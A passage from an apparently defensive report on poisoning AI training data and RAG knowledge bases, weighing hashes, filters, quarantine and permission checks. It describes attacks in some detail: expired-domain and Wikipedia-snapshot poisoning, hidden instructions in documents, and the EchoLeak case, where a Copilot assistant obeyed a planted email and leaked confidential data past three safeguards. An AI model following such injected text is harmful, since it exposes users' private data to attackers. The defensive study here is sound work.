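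Carlini and colleagues then tested whether replacing images was enough to affect a model. They replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. They chose images whose captions suited the attack, from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total to buy. In 60% of attempts, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label. Attacks meant to make a safety filter classify a harmless picture as sexual content succeeded more than 90% of the time.

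To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of that address's requests. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The team returned an error message instead of an image.

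The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used the method, and found none. In one dataset, a single domain had a new owner and changed images, but the new owner was a domain trader who displayed an advertisement. The search covered two datasets up to 2022, so it can't rule out attacks in other datasets or after 2022.

### Wikipedia edits just before a snapshot

Frontrunning poisoning works on sites where an attacker can control a page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia's volunteers undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes, so vandalism at a random moment would rarely reach a training set. But Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site, so developers download snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. If a bad edit is on a page when the snapshot program reaches it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it a minute later.

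The program copied the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. From earlier snapshots, Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. An attacker who edits too late misses the snapshot, and one who edits too early gives volunteers time to undo the change. The researchers estimated the chance of success as

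share of edits captured = average over all articles of P(no one has undone the edit) × (1 if the edit came before the snapshot, otherwise 0)

With the best timing, the result was 6.5%. They made no edits themselves, and worked from 18 months of Wikipedia's public edit history.

The 6.5% is easiest to understand as the chance that one well-timed edit to an average article ends up in the snapshot. The estimate is cautious because it assumes the worst case for the attacker wherever the exact time is uncertain and allows only one attempt per article. Carlini and colleagues also express it as 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles, but reaching that total would require editing the entire encyclopedia, which they expect edit limits and IP bans to prevent. The NSA repeats the figure without that qualification.

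Of 35 non-English Wikipedia editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimated share of an edition that could be poisoned ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so the timing of each snapshot is more predictable. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia for these languages.

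### Hashes and delays as remedies

To prevent split-view poisoning, the publisher can add a SHA-256 hash of each image to the list, and the download program can discard every image whose hash differs. The publisher has to compute the hash when it first collects the image. By the release date, some domains may have expired, as they had with COYO-700M, and an attacker could have bought them. Carlini and colleagues consider this perfect protection against the attack, but it discards a lot of data.

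Researchers measured how many images a strict hash check would discard from Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset for which they still had the original images. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online, although the researchers had found no sign of an attack on this dataset. A website may recompress or crop an image, or replace it with a sharper version, and any of these changes produces a new hash.

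A perceptual hash gives similar-looking images similar codes, so it tolerates minor changes to an image. The COYO-700M dataset includes perceptual hashes for its images. An attacker can exploit this tolerance by adjusting a poisoned image until its code matches the original's. Perceptual hashes are therefore useful for detecting accidental changes but offer little protection against a deliberate attack.

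For Wikipedia, the remedy is to lengthen the time for which a bad edit has to survive. If the snapshot program copied articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker could no longer aim at a particular moment. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism (a few slow cases pull the average far above the typical five minutes), so Carlini and colleagues estimate the protected share of articles as

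1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

This assumes that the attacker doesn't return with new accounts to restore his edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Volunteers undo about 90% of malicious edits within a day, so a day's hold would leave a fifth as much vandalism as a five-minute window does. Neither method helps much with rarely visited articles or edits so subtle that moderators accept them.

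Ordinary crawled pages have neither safeguard. Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, can publish a hash of its own copy so developers can check that their downloads match the archive. But nobody vouched for the page before the archive copied it, so there is no trusted original for comparison. Web pages also change often, and legitimate changes can be of any size, so a large difference between two versions is not evidence of tampering. Carlini and colleagues call any notion of which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best". They suggest accepting a claim only if many sites make it, which raises the separate problem of whether those sites are independent. The NSA advises organisations that lack the resources to vet crawled data to avoid it until better ways of establishing trust exist.

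### Which remedies have dataset publishers adopted?

Six of the ten datasets had begun to publish SHA-256 hashes by the time Carlini and colleagues revised their paper in or after July 2023. These were Conceptual Captions 3M, its 12-million-image successor, and four LAION datasets. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

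Hashes protect developers only if their software checks them. Two of the face datasets already had hashes before the study, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them. MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, which all appeared after the paper's first release, had no hashes, so wide publicity hadn't yet made including hashes routine.

Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in its snapshots. In a May 2025 guide, the NSA still urged collectors such as Wikipedia to randomise or delay snapshots, and described the snapshot times as known in advance. This suggests little had changed, although the NSA took its account of the attack from the 2023 paper and may not have checked whether it was still accurate.

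### Defences that begin at the knowledge base

In research up to 30 April 2026, Xu and colleagues counted 42 attacks that begin at the knowledge base but only four defences that mainly work there. Of the other 52 defences, 12 act during the search, 21 act on the retrieved passages, and 19 protect confidential information.

The gap in practice is probably smaller than 42 to 4. Xu and colleagues gave each paper one main category, so they counted a defence under another category if its ingestion check was secondary. They also selected 132 of the 552 papers that met their criteria and added three more, and a different selection might have given a different ratio. File permissions and digital signatures also protect a knowledge base, even though nobody published them as RAG defences. The count does show that few researchers have designed such checks for RAG or measured how well they stop poison.

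Besides the two that trace bad answers afterwards, the four defences include D-RAG and Proof-Carrying Answers, which establish provenance beforehand.

*D-RAG* (Andersen, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing a knowledge base among communities of experts, such as molecular biologists. A member submits new information with its sources. The other members compare the information with the sources and vote, and it is added only if at least 70% of the community approves. Software then records hashes of the information and its sources on a blockchain, an append-only log that many participants keep copies of.

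The vote is secret. Each member encrypts a 1 for yes or a 0 for no, in a form that allows the software to add up the votes without opening them. It relies on the rule

g^v₁ × g^v₂ = g^(v₁ + v₂)

where g is a fixed number and v₁ and v₂ are two members' votes. Multiplying the encrypted votes therefore gives an encrypted total, and the members decrypt only that. A separate proof shows that the proposer belongs to the community without revealing who he is. Andersen and colleagues modelled this on double-blind peer review, to keep personal bias out of the decision.

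D-RAG offers some protection when an attacker steals an expert's account, which signatures don't catch. The thief could propose a false document but would still have to persuade most of the community to accept it. But D-RAG deliberately hides who made each change, whereas the NSA wants that person to sign it so that investigators can find the source of bad data.

The experiments measured speed, not resistance to poisoning. On a laptop, the cryptography for a proposal and its vote took less than 0.6 seconds with up to 100 members. Answering a question also uses a second blockchain, on which several participants rank the documents with language models. That took about two minutes with 20 participants and five with 100, although the laptop ran the rankings one after another and a real network would be faster. Andersen and colleagues did not plant false documents to see whether experts would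 reject them, and they acknowledge that the system treats human opinion as the ground truth. They also left out the largest burden, the experts' time. In a community of 100, at least 70 people would have to read and approve each addition. A company could get part of the benefit by requiring a second signature on its travel policy.

Proof-Carrying Answers extends provenance from the documents to the answer. According to Mindstone's *Proof-Carrying Answers (PCA)*, a transcript of a talk presenting the research, the system gives each roughly paragraph-long passage its own cryptographic key during ingestion. The answer then carries a proof that traces it to its source passages. If someone has altered a passage since ingestion, the application can block it or decline to answer.

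The method's main limitation, which the speaker acknowledges, is that it detects only changes made after the system has committed to a passage. Text that was already false or malicious when it arrived passes, as it did in the travel policy example. He hopes the method will stop 58% to 60% of attacks, but the talk gives no experiment to support that figure. He recommends scanning documents before ingestion to deal with some of the remaining attacks.

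Even if every document is authentic and every citation genuine, the citations may not explain the answer. *ProvenAI* (2026), which describes a tool for measuring how retrieved documents influence answers, points out that passages the answer doesn't cite can still shape it. An employee might therefore see a hotel limit that the model took from the wiki, with a link to the finance department's signed policy beneath it.

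## Can filters recognise poisoned content?

Filters can catch some poisoned content that passes source checks, such as hidden text in an approved file. They work fairly well against hidden, garbled or repetitive text, but poorly against plausible false statements.

### Cleaning files during ingestion

The simplest filters remove material that readers can't see, without judging whether it is malicious. An operator can begin by accepting only a few file types and checking that each file's contents match its extension. AWS's *Securing the RAG ingestion pipeline*, a blog post for people who build RAG applications, describes a more thorough method known as a format break:

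1. A program converts each uploaded file to a PDF.
2. Textract, Amazon's text-recognition service, turns the PDF into an image and reads the words from the image.
3. Another program saves those words as a plain text file, and the knowledge base ingests only that file.

In the post's example, an attacker adds a link to malware, in white letters on a white background, to a document about downloading a company's software. The white letters don't show in the image made during the format break, so they never reach the knowledge base. Macros, scripts, embedded files, metadata and invisible zero-width Unicode characters also disappear.

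The conversion has drawbacks. Textract reads printed text in six European languages, so documents in other languages need a different service. The plain text file contains no diagrams or photographs. A recognition error could turn £150 into £750 even without an attacker. The new file also has a different hash from the original and no signature or content credential, so the operator has to verify the original before converting it and hash the result afterwards.

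Software can delete comments, hidden elements and zero-width characters from web pages. Tran and colleagues list removing hidden prompts from HTML, the code behind web pages, among the proposed defences. Deleting every zero-width character would damage some legitimate text, because Persian spelling uses one such character and many emoji consist of several characters joined by another.

An operator can also extract a file's text directly and compare it with the text from the image. Words that appear only in the direct extraction were probably invisible on the page, and someone may have tried to hide them. Cleaning alone discards this evidence. Some differences are innocent, such as form fields or descriptions of pictures for blind readers, so a person has to check the larger differences.

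AWS adds checks for text that survives conversion. A language detector scores how confidently it can identify the document's language. Encoded text, such as a command disguised as a string of random-looking letters, lowers the score. If the score falls below a threshold (AWS suggests 85%), the application sends the document to a language model that tries to decode it. A small classifier then labels the document as suspicious or not, and suspicious documents go to a separate folder for human review. However, a short encoded string in a long document might hardly change the score.

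AWS publishes no test results for this design and warns that the filters may not catch everything. Mechanical cleaning would remove the hidden line from the job applicant's CV, unless he had made it just dark enough for the software to read. It would miss the false hotel limit, which is in visible text.

### Improbable words

Several detectors rely on the fact that some poisoned text reads oddly. Perplexity measures this by averaging how improbable each token is, given the tokens before it:

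perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability that a language model gives to token tᵢ. If the model gave every token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Strings of unrelated words score much higher than ordinary prose, so a filter can remove any passage that scores above a chosen threshold.

Perplexity filters work when an attacker has used a search program to swap words until the passage ranks well, because the result is often gibberish. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, found that a perplexity filter removed at least 99.6% of such passages, but only 21% to 62% when the attack also kept the wording natural. Passages written by a language model are harder still to detect. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that a perplexity filter missed all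 of the original PoisonedRAG passages for Natural Questions. Perplexity also failed in a test on Reddit text, described in the section on sources that anyone can edit.

GMTP, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, checks only the words that made the search return the passage. It has four steps:

1. The filter calculates how much each token contributed to the match between the passage and the question, and picks up to ten tokens with the largest effect.
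2. It hides each of these tokens in turn and has BERT, a small language model, predict the missing token from the words around it.
3. It averages the five lowest probabilities that BERT gave to the real tokens.
4. It removes the passage if this average is less than a tenth of the usual value for relevant, clean documents.

A word that an attacker inserted to raise a passage's ranking usually doesn't fit its sentence, so BERT gives it a very low probability. On Natural Questions, the average probability was about 0.02% for PoisonedRAG passages and between 18% and 29% for clean ones. Kim and colleagues tested the GMTP filter against three attacks, using 200 questions from each of three datasets. With their main search program, the filter removed at least 99.9% of the poisoned documents retrieved. PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 80% to 3.5%, while accuracy without an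 attack fell from 59.5% to 56.5%. GMTP was about 20% faster than filtering by perplexity.

These results apply to poisoned documents that contain unnatural words. Kim and colleagues did not test well-written false documents, and they acknowledge that GMTP may struggle with them. The altered wiki page, for example, contains no words inserted to raise its ranking. GMTP can also remove useful passages. With no attack under way, it lowered a standard score for the quality of search results on MS-MARCO from 0.171 to between 0.114 and 0.132.

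### Passages that resemble each other

An attacker who plants five passages in support of one false answer tends to produce five similar passages. GuardRAG, which Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, describe, looks for such groups among the search results. It fetches ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates, and groups the remaining passages by the distance between their embeddings. It then scores every group of three or more:

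suspicion = relevance to the question × log(group size + 1) ÷ average distance from the group's centre

GuardRAG deletes the group with the highest score, and the model answers from what is left. The method needs no training and no extra calls to a language model.

Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG on 100 questions from each of three datasets, with five poisoned passages per question. Against the PoisonedRAG attack, the filter removed all the poison on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and 95% on MS-MARCO. It wrongly removed 6%, 3% and 10% of the clean passages, respectively. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the attack's success rate fell from 40% to zero. Each question took an average of 7.7 seconds on two graphics cards, but they don't give the time without the filter, so the added delay is unclear. They also tested an attacker who could observe the filter's decisions and adjust the poison.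 Against this attacker, GuardRAG removed 72% of the poison, and the attack succeeded on 23% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 77% without the filter.

The method treats agreement between passages as suspicious, so it can also remove correct passages that agree. When Jiao and colleagues added reworded copies of correct passages and no poison, GuardRAG removed 36% of the passages and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. One test used a question about which Pennsylvania county contains the town of Macungie. The filter deleted all five poisoned passages and the four that named the right county, leaving only an advertisement for apartments. The model still answered correctly, presumably because it had learned the answer in training.

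GuardRAG is also poorly suited to single-document attacks such as CorruptRAG, because one planted passage can't form a group of three. If several honest passages agree, the filter may delete them and leave the poisoned one.

### Counting words with FilterRAG

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use the wording of the question as the signal. A poisoned passage often repeats words from the question and from the answer that the attacker wants. Their filter, FilterRAG, has a small language model answer the question from each passage separately, and then calculates

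frequency density = occurrences of words similar to those in the question or answer ÷ number of different words in the passage

For example, a passage scores 0.4 if it has 20 different words and matching words occur eight times. FilterRAG removes passages that score 0.2 or more. A variant, ML-FilterRAG, feeds this score and three others, including perplexity, into a program trained on labelled examples.

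The test used 100 questions from each of the same three datasets. Edemacu and colleagues gave the filter two poisoned and two clean passages per question and kept two afterwards. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the attack's success rate fell from 86% to 3% with either version of the filter. Accuracy was 77% with FilterRAG and 80% with ML-FilterRAG, compared with 83% without poison. Edemacu and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to clean passages that the filters removed by mistake, but don't report how many. They leave the filters' computational demands for later work, although running a small model on every retrieved passage will take noticeable time.

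The results depend heavily on the threshold. On MS-MARCO with GPT-4, a threshold of 0.1 left almost no poison but reduced accuracy to 62%. At 0.2, about 7% of the remaining passages were poisoned and accuracy was 84%. At 0.3, 23% were poisoned and accuracy fell to 76%. An operator who doesn't know what the poison will look like can't tune the threshold this way. Legitimate pages may also score high, especially FAQ pages, which repeat the question and give a short answer. Edemacu and colleagues tested only PoisonedRAG, so the results don't show whether the signal appears in other attacks.

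### Hidden instructions and a second model as judge

A developer can train a classifier to catch hidden instructions, using documents with and without text addressed to the model. AWS suggests adapting BERT for this because it is small and free to modify. Tran and colleagues describe TaskTracker, which detects whether a document has changed a model's task by comparing the model's internal activity before and after it reads the document. This requires access to that activity, which companies that sell models over the internet usually don't provide.

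A second language model can judge whether a passage's claims are credible. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines such a judge with two checks that need less computation. A grouping check sorts the top 50 passages into three groups by meaning, using a different embedding model from the search, and keeps the largest group. An overlap check discards passages that begin by repeating the user's question. The judge answers the question without using the passages, then summarises each passage's claims. It removes passages that strongly contradict its answer, unless there is evidence that the facts have changed, and keeps those it cannot classify with confidence.

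In tests on 100 questions per dataset, the grouping and overlap checks together reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. They added about 12 milliseconds per question. On Natural Questions, the overlap check alone reduced the rate to 4%, while the judge alone left it at 68%.

The judge became useful when the poisoned text no longer repeated the question. Without that repetition, the overlap check removed almost nothing, and the attack succeeded on 32% of Natural Questions. Adding the judge reduced this to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but each question took 16 to 19 seconds longer.

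Bin Munir and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, but their counts allow an estimate. In the test with reworded questions, the two checks that need less computation removed about 17 of the 50 passages. Only two or three of those removed were poisoned, so the checks discarded roughly a third of the clean passages. Many of these were probably irrelevant to the question, which would have limited the damage. The damage was greater on HotpotQA, where an answer needs facts from several passages. Accuracy there was 58% with the filter on during an attack, compared with 74% without a filter or poison.

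A judge model can only check claims against what it learned in training. Bin Munir and colleagues asked ten questions about events after the model's training, and the judge gave no verdict on any of them. It would also be unable to check whether a company pays £150 or £400 for a hotel. Because the judge has to read the suspect passage, an attacker could hide an instruction there aimed at the judge. AWS says general-purpose models are easier targets because nobody has tuned them to detect these attacks.

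### How the test poison affects the results

Many filters may have done well in tests because the poison was unusually easy to recognise. PoisonedRAG's published code puts the target question at the start of every planted passage. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that eight used poison of this kind. A filter could score well in those eight by detecting the repeated question, even if it was poor at detecting false or malicious content. Another five evaluations used poison recognisable by its length or by repeated text.

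Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question from the original PoisonedRAG passages. The search still returned 93% of the edited passages. They then ran several filters on the original and edited passages, using an ordinary desktop processor.

| Filter and signal | Poison missed, question included | Poison missed, question deleted | Clean passages wrongly removed | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
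| Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 503 ms |
| RAGuard: perplexity and similarity to the question | 19% | 76% | 6–7% | 487 ms |
| TrustRAG: clustering | 0% | 7% | 15% | 125 ms |
| RAGDefender: clustering and shared terms | 5% | 17% | 3–12% | 19 ms |
| Duplicate removal | 68% | 99% | under 1% | 0.4 ms |

The TrustRAG in the table is a clustering filter from other researchers, not the committee for scoring sources described earlier. The two clustering filters remained mostly effective, although they removed more clean passages than the perplexity filter did. The comparison used only 40 questions and a store of about 24,000 documents, so modest differences between filters mean little, but the jump in RAGuard's miss rate is too large to dismiss.

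Kumar and Sahaym also explain how a filter can look accurate but fail in use. Researchers often report how well a filter ranks passages by suspicion. A ranking score of 0.95 means that the filter rates a random poisoned passage as more suspicious than a random clean one 95% of the time. An application also needs a threshold above which it removes a passage. When Kumar and Sahaym changed the length of poisoned medical passages to match that of clean ones, their own experimental filter kept a ranking score of 0.95 but missed 98.6% of the poison at its existing threshold. A new threshold that allowed 5% false alarms reduced this to 32%, but an operator has no reason to recalibrate until someone notices the attack.

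Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-alarm rate at the threshold in use. Without that rate, a reader can't tell whether a filter recognises poison or simply removes a lot of text.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm an operator, because almost all documents are clean. In an invented example, a knowledge base holds one million documents, 100 of them poisoned. A filter catches 95% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

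| | Documents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 100 | 95 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, or about 0.9%. Reviewing each flagged document for five minutes would take about 840 hours. Deleting everything flagged would be quicker, but the company would lose nearly 10,000 good documents. The five poisoned documents that the filter missed would remain, and one may be enough to change an answer. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, a hundredth of the rate in the example.

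Laboratory tests that use a lot of poisoned content hide this problem. Half of the passages in the FilterRAG test were poisoned, so even a fairly inaccurate filter would have been correct about many of the passages it removed.

When a filter runs after the search, nobody reviews its decisions, because the user is waiting for an answer. Most questions will involve no poisoned content, so anything the filter removes for them is a mistake. With no attack, GuardRAG still removed 11% of the passages, although accuracy stayed at 90%.

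A filter can also cause the error it was meant to prevent. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without a defence. It found that defences blocked some attacks but introduced the attacker's answer on some other questions. A fall in the overall attack success rate hides these new errors, and the ranking of the defences changed depending on how the errors were counted.

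### Poison that fits in

Xu and colleagues describe a "signal mismatch" between recent attacks and the filters meant to stop them. Filters that work during or after the search often rely on poison being abnormal, poorly supported by other passages, or easy to separate from clean text. Recent attacks use fluent text that ranks well and resembles the rest of the collection, so better detection of abnormal text won't help much against them.

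CorruptRAG presents the right answer as out of date. An honest policy update also has to describe earlier information as out of date, such as when a new hotel limit replaces the old one. A filter strict enough to remove every such passage would also block the company's genuine policy updates.

The altered wiki page is even harder to detect. It differs from the correct page by one number, and an honest editor would have written the same text if the company had raised the limit to £400. No filter that reads only this page can tell the poisoned version from a real update, however capable its model. Xu and colleagues recommend that future defences rely less on whether a passage looks abnormal and more on its provenance, how it behaves across many questions, or how much it influences the answer.

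### Tests against attackers who know the filter

A developer should assume that a determined attacker will learn how a filter works, especially if the code is public. Xu and colleagues found that few defences had faced an adaptive attacker, and they single out two that had. *Protection Is Not One Event*, a 2026 survey of 47 studies of poisoning, prompt injection and provenance, rates about half of them as reasonably sound on adaptive testing. The two surveys cover different papers and address slightly different questions, so their figures don't contradict each other. In adaptive tests, filters generally miss far more poison once the attacker knows how they work.

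Even studies that test adaptive attackers often leave out the most capable ones. Bin Munir and colleagues defined three levels of attacker who know about their filter, but tested only the least informed. *ShieldRAG* (2026) goes further and gives the attacker the filter's exact thresholds and up to ten attempts per question to rewrite the poison. A low attack success rate from a test without an adaptive attacker is best read as evidence only about existing poison, including attacks copied from a public repository.

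### Where filters are worth using

Most attackers won't study a company's filter, and many will reuse published methods. Duplicate removal takes less than a millisecond per question, and the faster TRIS checks take about 12 milliseconds. These delays are short enough to justify a filter that stops only crude poison. Filters also limit an attacker's choices. An attacker who can't plant five copies of a passage or fill a page with search terms has to write natural text that ranks well without them, and may need to test several versions. However, Bin Munir and colleagues found that a single check can be easy to avoid. After rewording, nearly all of the planted passages still reached the top 50 results.

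Mechanical cleaning is the easiest filter to justify because it doesn't depend on guessing what malicious text looks like. Even an attacker who knows that the application reads only the rendered page can't get invisible text through. With the other filters, an operator can reduce the harm from false alarms by holding flagged documents for review instead of deleting them, and by using a fast filter to choose which documents a slower judge examines.

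Filters are also more useful where poison is more common. In the illustration above, one document in 10,000 was poisoned. Suppose instead that the operator screens only 10,000 files from unknown senders, and 100 of them are poisoned. The same filter would flag 95 poisoned files and 99 clean ones. About half of the flagged files would be poisoned, and a reviewer would have 194 files to check instead of 10,094.

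## How should content supplied by users and outside senders be treated?

To screen unknown senders more closely, an application has to know who wrote the content it reads. A login doesn't establish this because it identifies only an account, which a malicious owner or a thief may be using. Even an honest user may upload a file that someone else wrote. For example, when a recruiter uploads a candidate's CV, the application records the recruiter as the source, although the candidate wrote it, including any hidden text.

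In *Trojan Hippo*, a study of attacks on assistants' memory, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) assume that the user can be trusted, but not the emails and web pages that the assistant reads for them. An application can make the same distinction by recording the account that supplied each piece of content separately from its author, and treating the author as unknown unless there is evidence, such as a signature.

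How strict the checks need to be depends on whom the content can reach.

| Content | Who may have written it | Whom it can affect | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user, or the author of text he pasted | Usually only that user | Limits on length and number of requests |
| Upload | Anyone | The user, or everyone who shares the knowledge base | File limits, quarantine, review |
| Email or shared document | Anyone who knows the user's address | The recipient | Separation from internal documents |
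| Feedback | Any user | Everyone who uses the retrained model | No automatic learning |
| Saved memory | The author of any of the above | The user in later sessions, or everyone who shares the memory | Source labels, confirmation before use |

### Prompts and uploads

A user who types a false hotel limit into his own prompt mostly misleads himself, so prompts need fairly light checks for poison. AWS's *GENSEC04-BP02 Sanitize and validate user inputs to foundation models* recommends limiting prompt length and the number of requests a user can make. It also suggests checking prompts against lists of allowed and forbidden content, or having a second model judge them. A request limit slows an attacker who needs to test many versions of his text. A length limit helps less, because a sentence giving the Leeds limit as £400 takes only about 30 characters.

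The safest default is to use an uploaded file only in the conversation where the user supplied it. Any poison in it then affects one person's answers for a short time. The risk is much greater if the application adds the file to a shared knowledge base. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends using tools that detect hidden text to validate every document before adding it to the knowledge base. It also recommends reviewing the combined collection after merging data from different sources, because they may contradict each other. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the category remains in OWASP's 2026 list.

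In practice, an operator can put uploads through a quarantine:

1. The application accepts a few file types up to a fixed size, and stores the files where the search can't reach them.
2. Software cleans and screens each file, using the filters described in the previous section.
3. Someone responsible for the subject reads the cleaned text, compares it with existing documents, and approves or rejects it.
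4. The application stores the approved passages with the names of the uploader, the approver and, if known, the author.

Reviewers catch different problems depending on their expertise. Someone in IT could spot a hidden instruction but probably wouldn't know that the Leeds limit should be £150, whereas someone in finance would. Review also takes time, so an operator should limit it to the files that other people need.

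### When one customer's upload reaches another customer's answers

Review by a subject expert works less well when several companies share an application. Suppose a software firm runs an expenses assistant for many clients and keeps all their documents in one index. An employee of one client, Alder, uploads a travel guide that gives the hotel limit in Leeds as £400. At another client, Birch, the limit is £150. When a Birch employee asks how much she may spend, the search ranks Alder's guide first because it matches her wording better than Birch's own policy does, and the assistant answers £400.

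This can happen without an attacker, since £400 may be the correct limit at Alder. A hostile employee at Alder could also cause it deliberately by writing a passage that ranks well for the question. The controls have the same effect in both cases:

| Control | Effect on Alder's guide |
|---|---|
| Login | Passes, because the uploader has a valid account |
| Limits on file type and length | Passes, because it is a short, ordinary document |
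| Content screening | Passes, because the text is visible and plausible |
| Review by the software firm | Probably passes, because the reviewer doesn't know Birch's limit |
| Permission check when Birch's employee asks | Stopped, because the guide belongs to Alder |
| Separate store for each customer | Stopped, because the search looks only in Birch's store |

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the permission check as a second condition on the search:

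results = { d in D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

Here q is the question, u the user, D the collection, d a document in it, and θ the lowest relevance score the search accepts. The rule P determines whether u may see d. An ordinary search applies only the first condition, so it returns Alder's guide to anyone whose question resembles it.

Arceo and Narsing tested the check with three invented customers, each with 100 documents. They asked 300 questions in which one customer's user sought another customer's material. At least one passage belonging to another customer was returned for 98% to 100% of the questions without the check, and for none with it. They also tried 90 prompts designed to bypass the system's restrictions. None got past the check, because it runs in the search software, which isn't affected by how a prompt is worded. The check added about 19 milliseconds to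 each search.

This small test used synthetic documents and measured leaks of confidential material, not poisoning. The result should still apply to poisoning, because a passage can't mislead anyone at Birch if Birch's assistant can't retrieve it.

The check is reliable only if the application takes the ownership label from the uploader's account rather than from a form, where an attacker could enter another customer's name. The check also has to run on the operator's server, because users could modify a program on their own devices to skip it. In the test, moving the whole sequence of searches and model calls to the server added about three seconds per answer.

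The database should apply the permission rule during the search. If the application removes other customers' passages after the search, those passages may already have taken most of the places in the results. When Arceo and Narsing filtered afterwards, the share of relevant passages that reached the top five results fell from 100% in a store of 100 passages to 0.2% in a store of 50,000. A hostile customer could exploit this by uploading thousands of passages about hotel limits. The filter would hide these passages from Birch's employees, but the passages could still push Birch's own policy out of the results.

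Separate stores avoid that problem and don't depend on a rule working correctly at every search. However, if each customer gets a complete copy of the system, the cost rises with the number of customers, even if they rarely use it. Separating the stores but sharing the model is cheaper, and it is safe as long as each prompt contains only material that the user may see. Alder still needs quarantine and review, because neither separate stores nor permission checks protect its staff from a false document at Alder itself.

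### Incoming email and the EchoLeak flaw

Quarantine is impractical for most email because people need to read it soon after it arrives. The operator also can't choose the senders. But the application can keep outside messages separate from internal documents when it builds a prompt. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across a company's email and files, did not do this in early 2025, and the resulting flaw became known as EchoLeak.

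*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Copilot from public reports. Copilot could read all the emails and files that its user could open. An outsider only had to send that user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot about her work, its search could fetch that email along with confidential documents. The model would then follow the instructions and put details from those documents into a web address in its answer. Her software would load that address automatically, without a click, and so send the details to the attacker.

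Microsoft had three relevant checks in place, and the researchers who found the flaw got past all of them:

- A classifier looked for injected instructions, but it missed an email that read like an ordinary business request.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise every way of writing a link.
- A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service could pass requests on to other sites.

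Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft, which deployed a fix on its own servers in May. Aim published the details on 11 June, as SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reported. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft stated that nobody had exploited it and that customers didn't need to do anything. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft later changed Copilot to remove embedded images and certain links from outside content, among other changes.

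Those changes block the known route, but the more basic mistake was putting a stranger's email and confidential documents in the same prompt. Reddy and Gujral propose that an assistant should answer from internal sources by default and use outside messages only when the user asks for them. They argue that this design would have stopped EchoLeak, though they ran no experiments. The rule would be awkward for some ordinary questions that need both kinds of source, such as whether a supplier's latest email agrees with the signed contract.

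The same rule should cover shared documents. A file that an outsider shares may appear in the same list as the user's own files, so the application should classify it by author rather than folder.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, counts a dozen products with flaws similar to EchoLeak. In each, the assistant had access to private data, read text from an attacker, and had some way to send data out. Removing the ability to send data out limits what the model can do after reading untrusted text, and this defence doesn't depend on validation.

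### Feedback used for training

Many applications let users rate or correct answers, and a developer can train the next model on this feedback. Any poisoned feedback then affects everyone who uses that model. AWS recommends restricting what users can contribute directly to training, keeping earlier versions of the data, and watching the model's output for sudden changes. Some organisations also deliberately poison a copy of their own data to see how the model behaves. AWS gives no figures on how well any of these measures work.

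A developer shouldn't count on honest users' contributions to dilute poisoned ones, given what Souly and colleagues found about large training sets. They tested written examples, not ratings, but their results are a good reason to limit how many examples each account can contribute and to look for groups of accounts that send similar ones.

The simplest precaution is not to train the model automatically on chats. Staff can instead use poor ratings to find answers that need checking, and write the corrected training examples themselves. This slows improvement and gives the developer far fewer examples than users would have supplied.

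### Links that plant recommendations in memory

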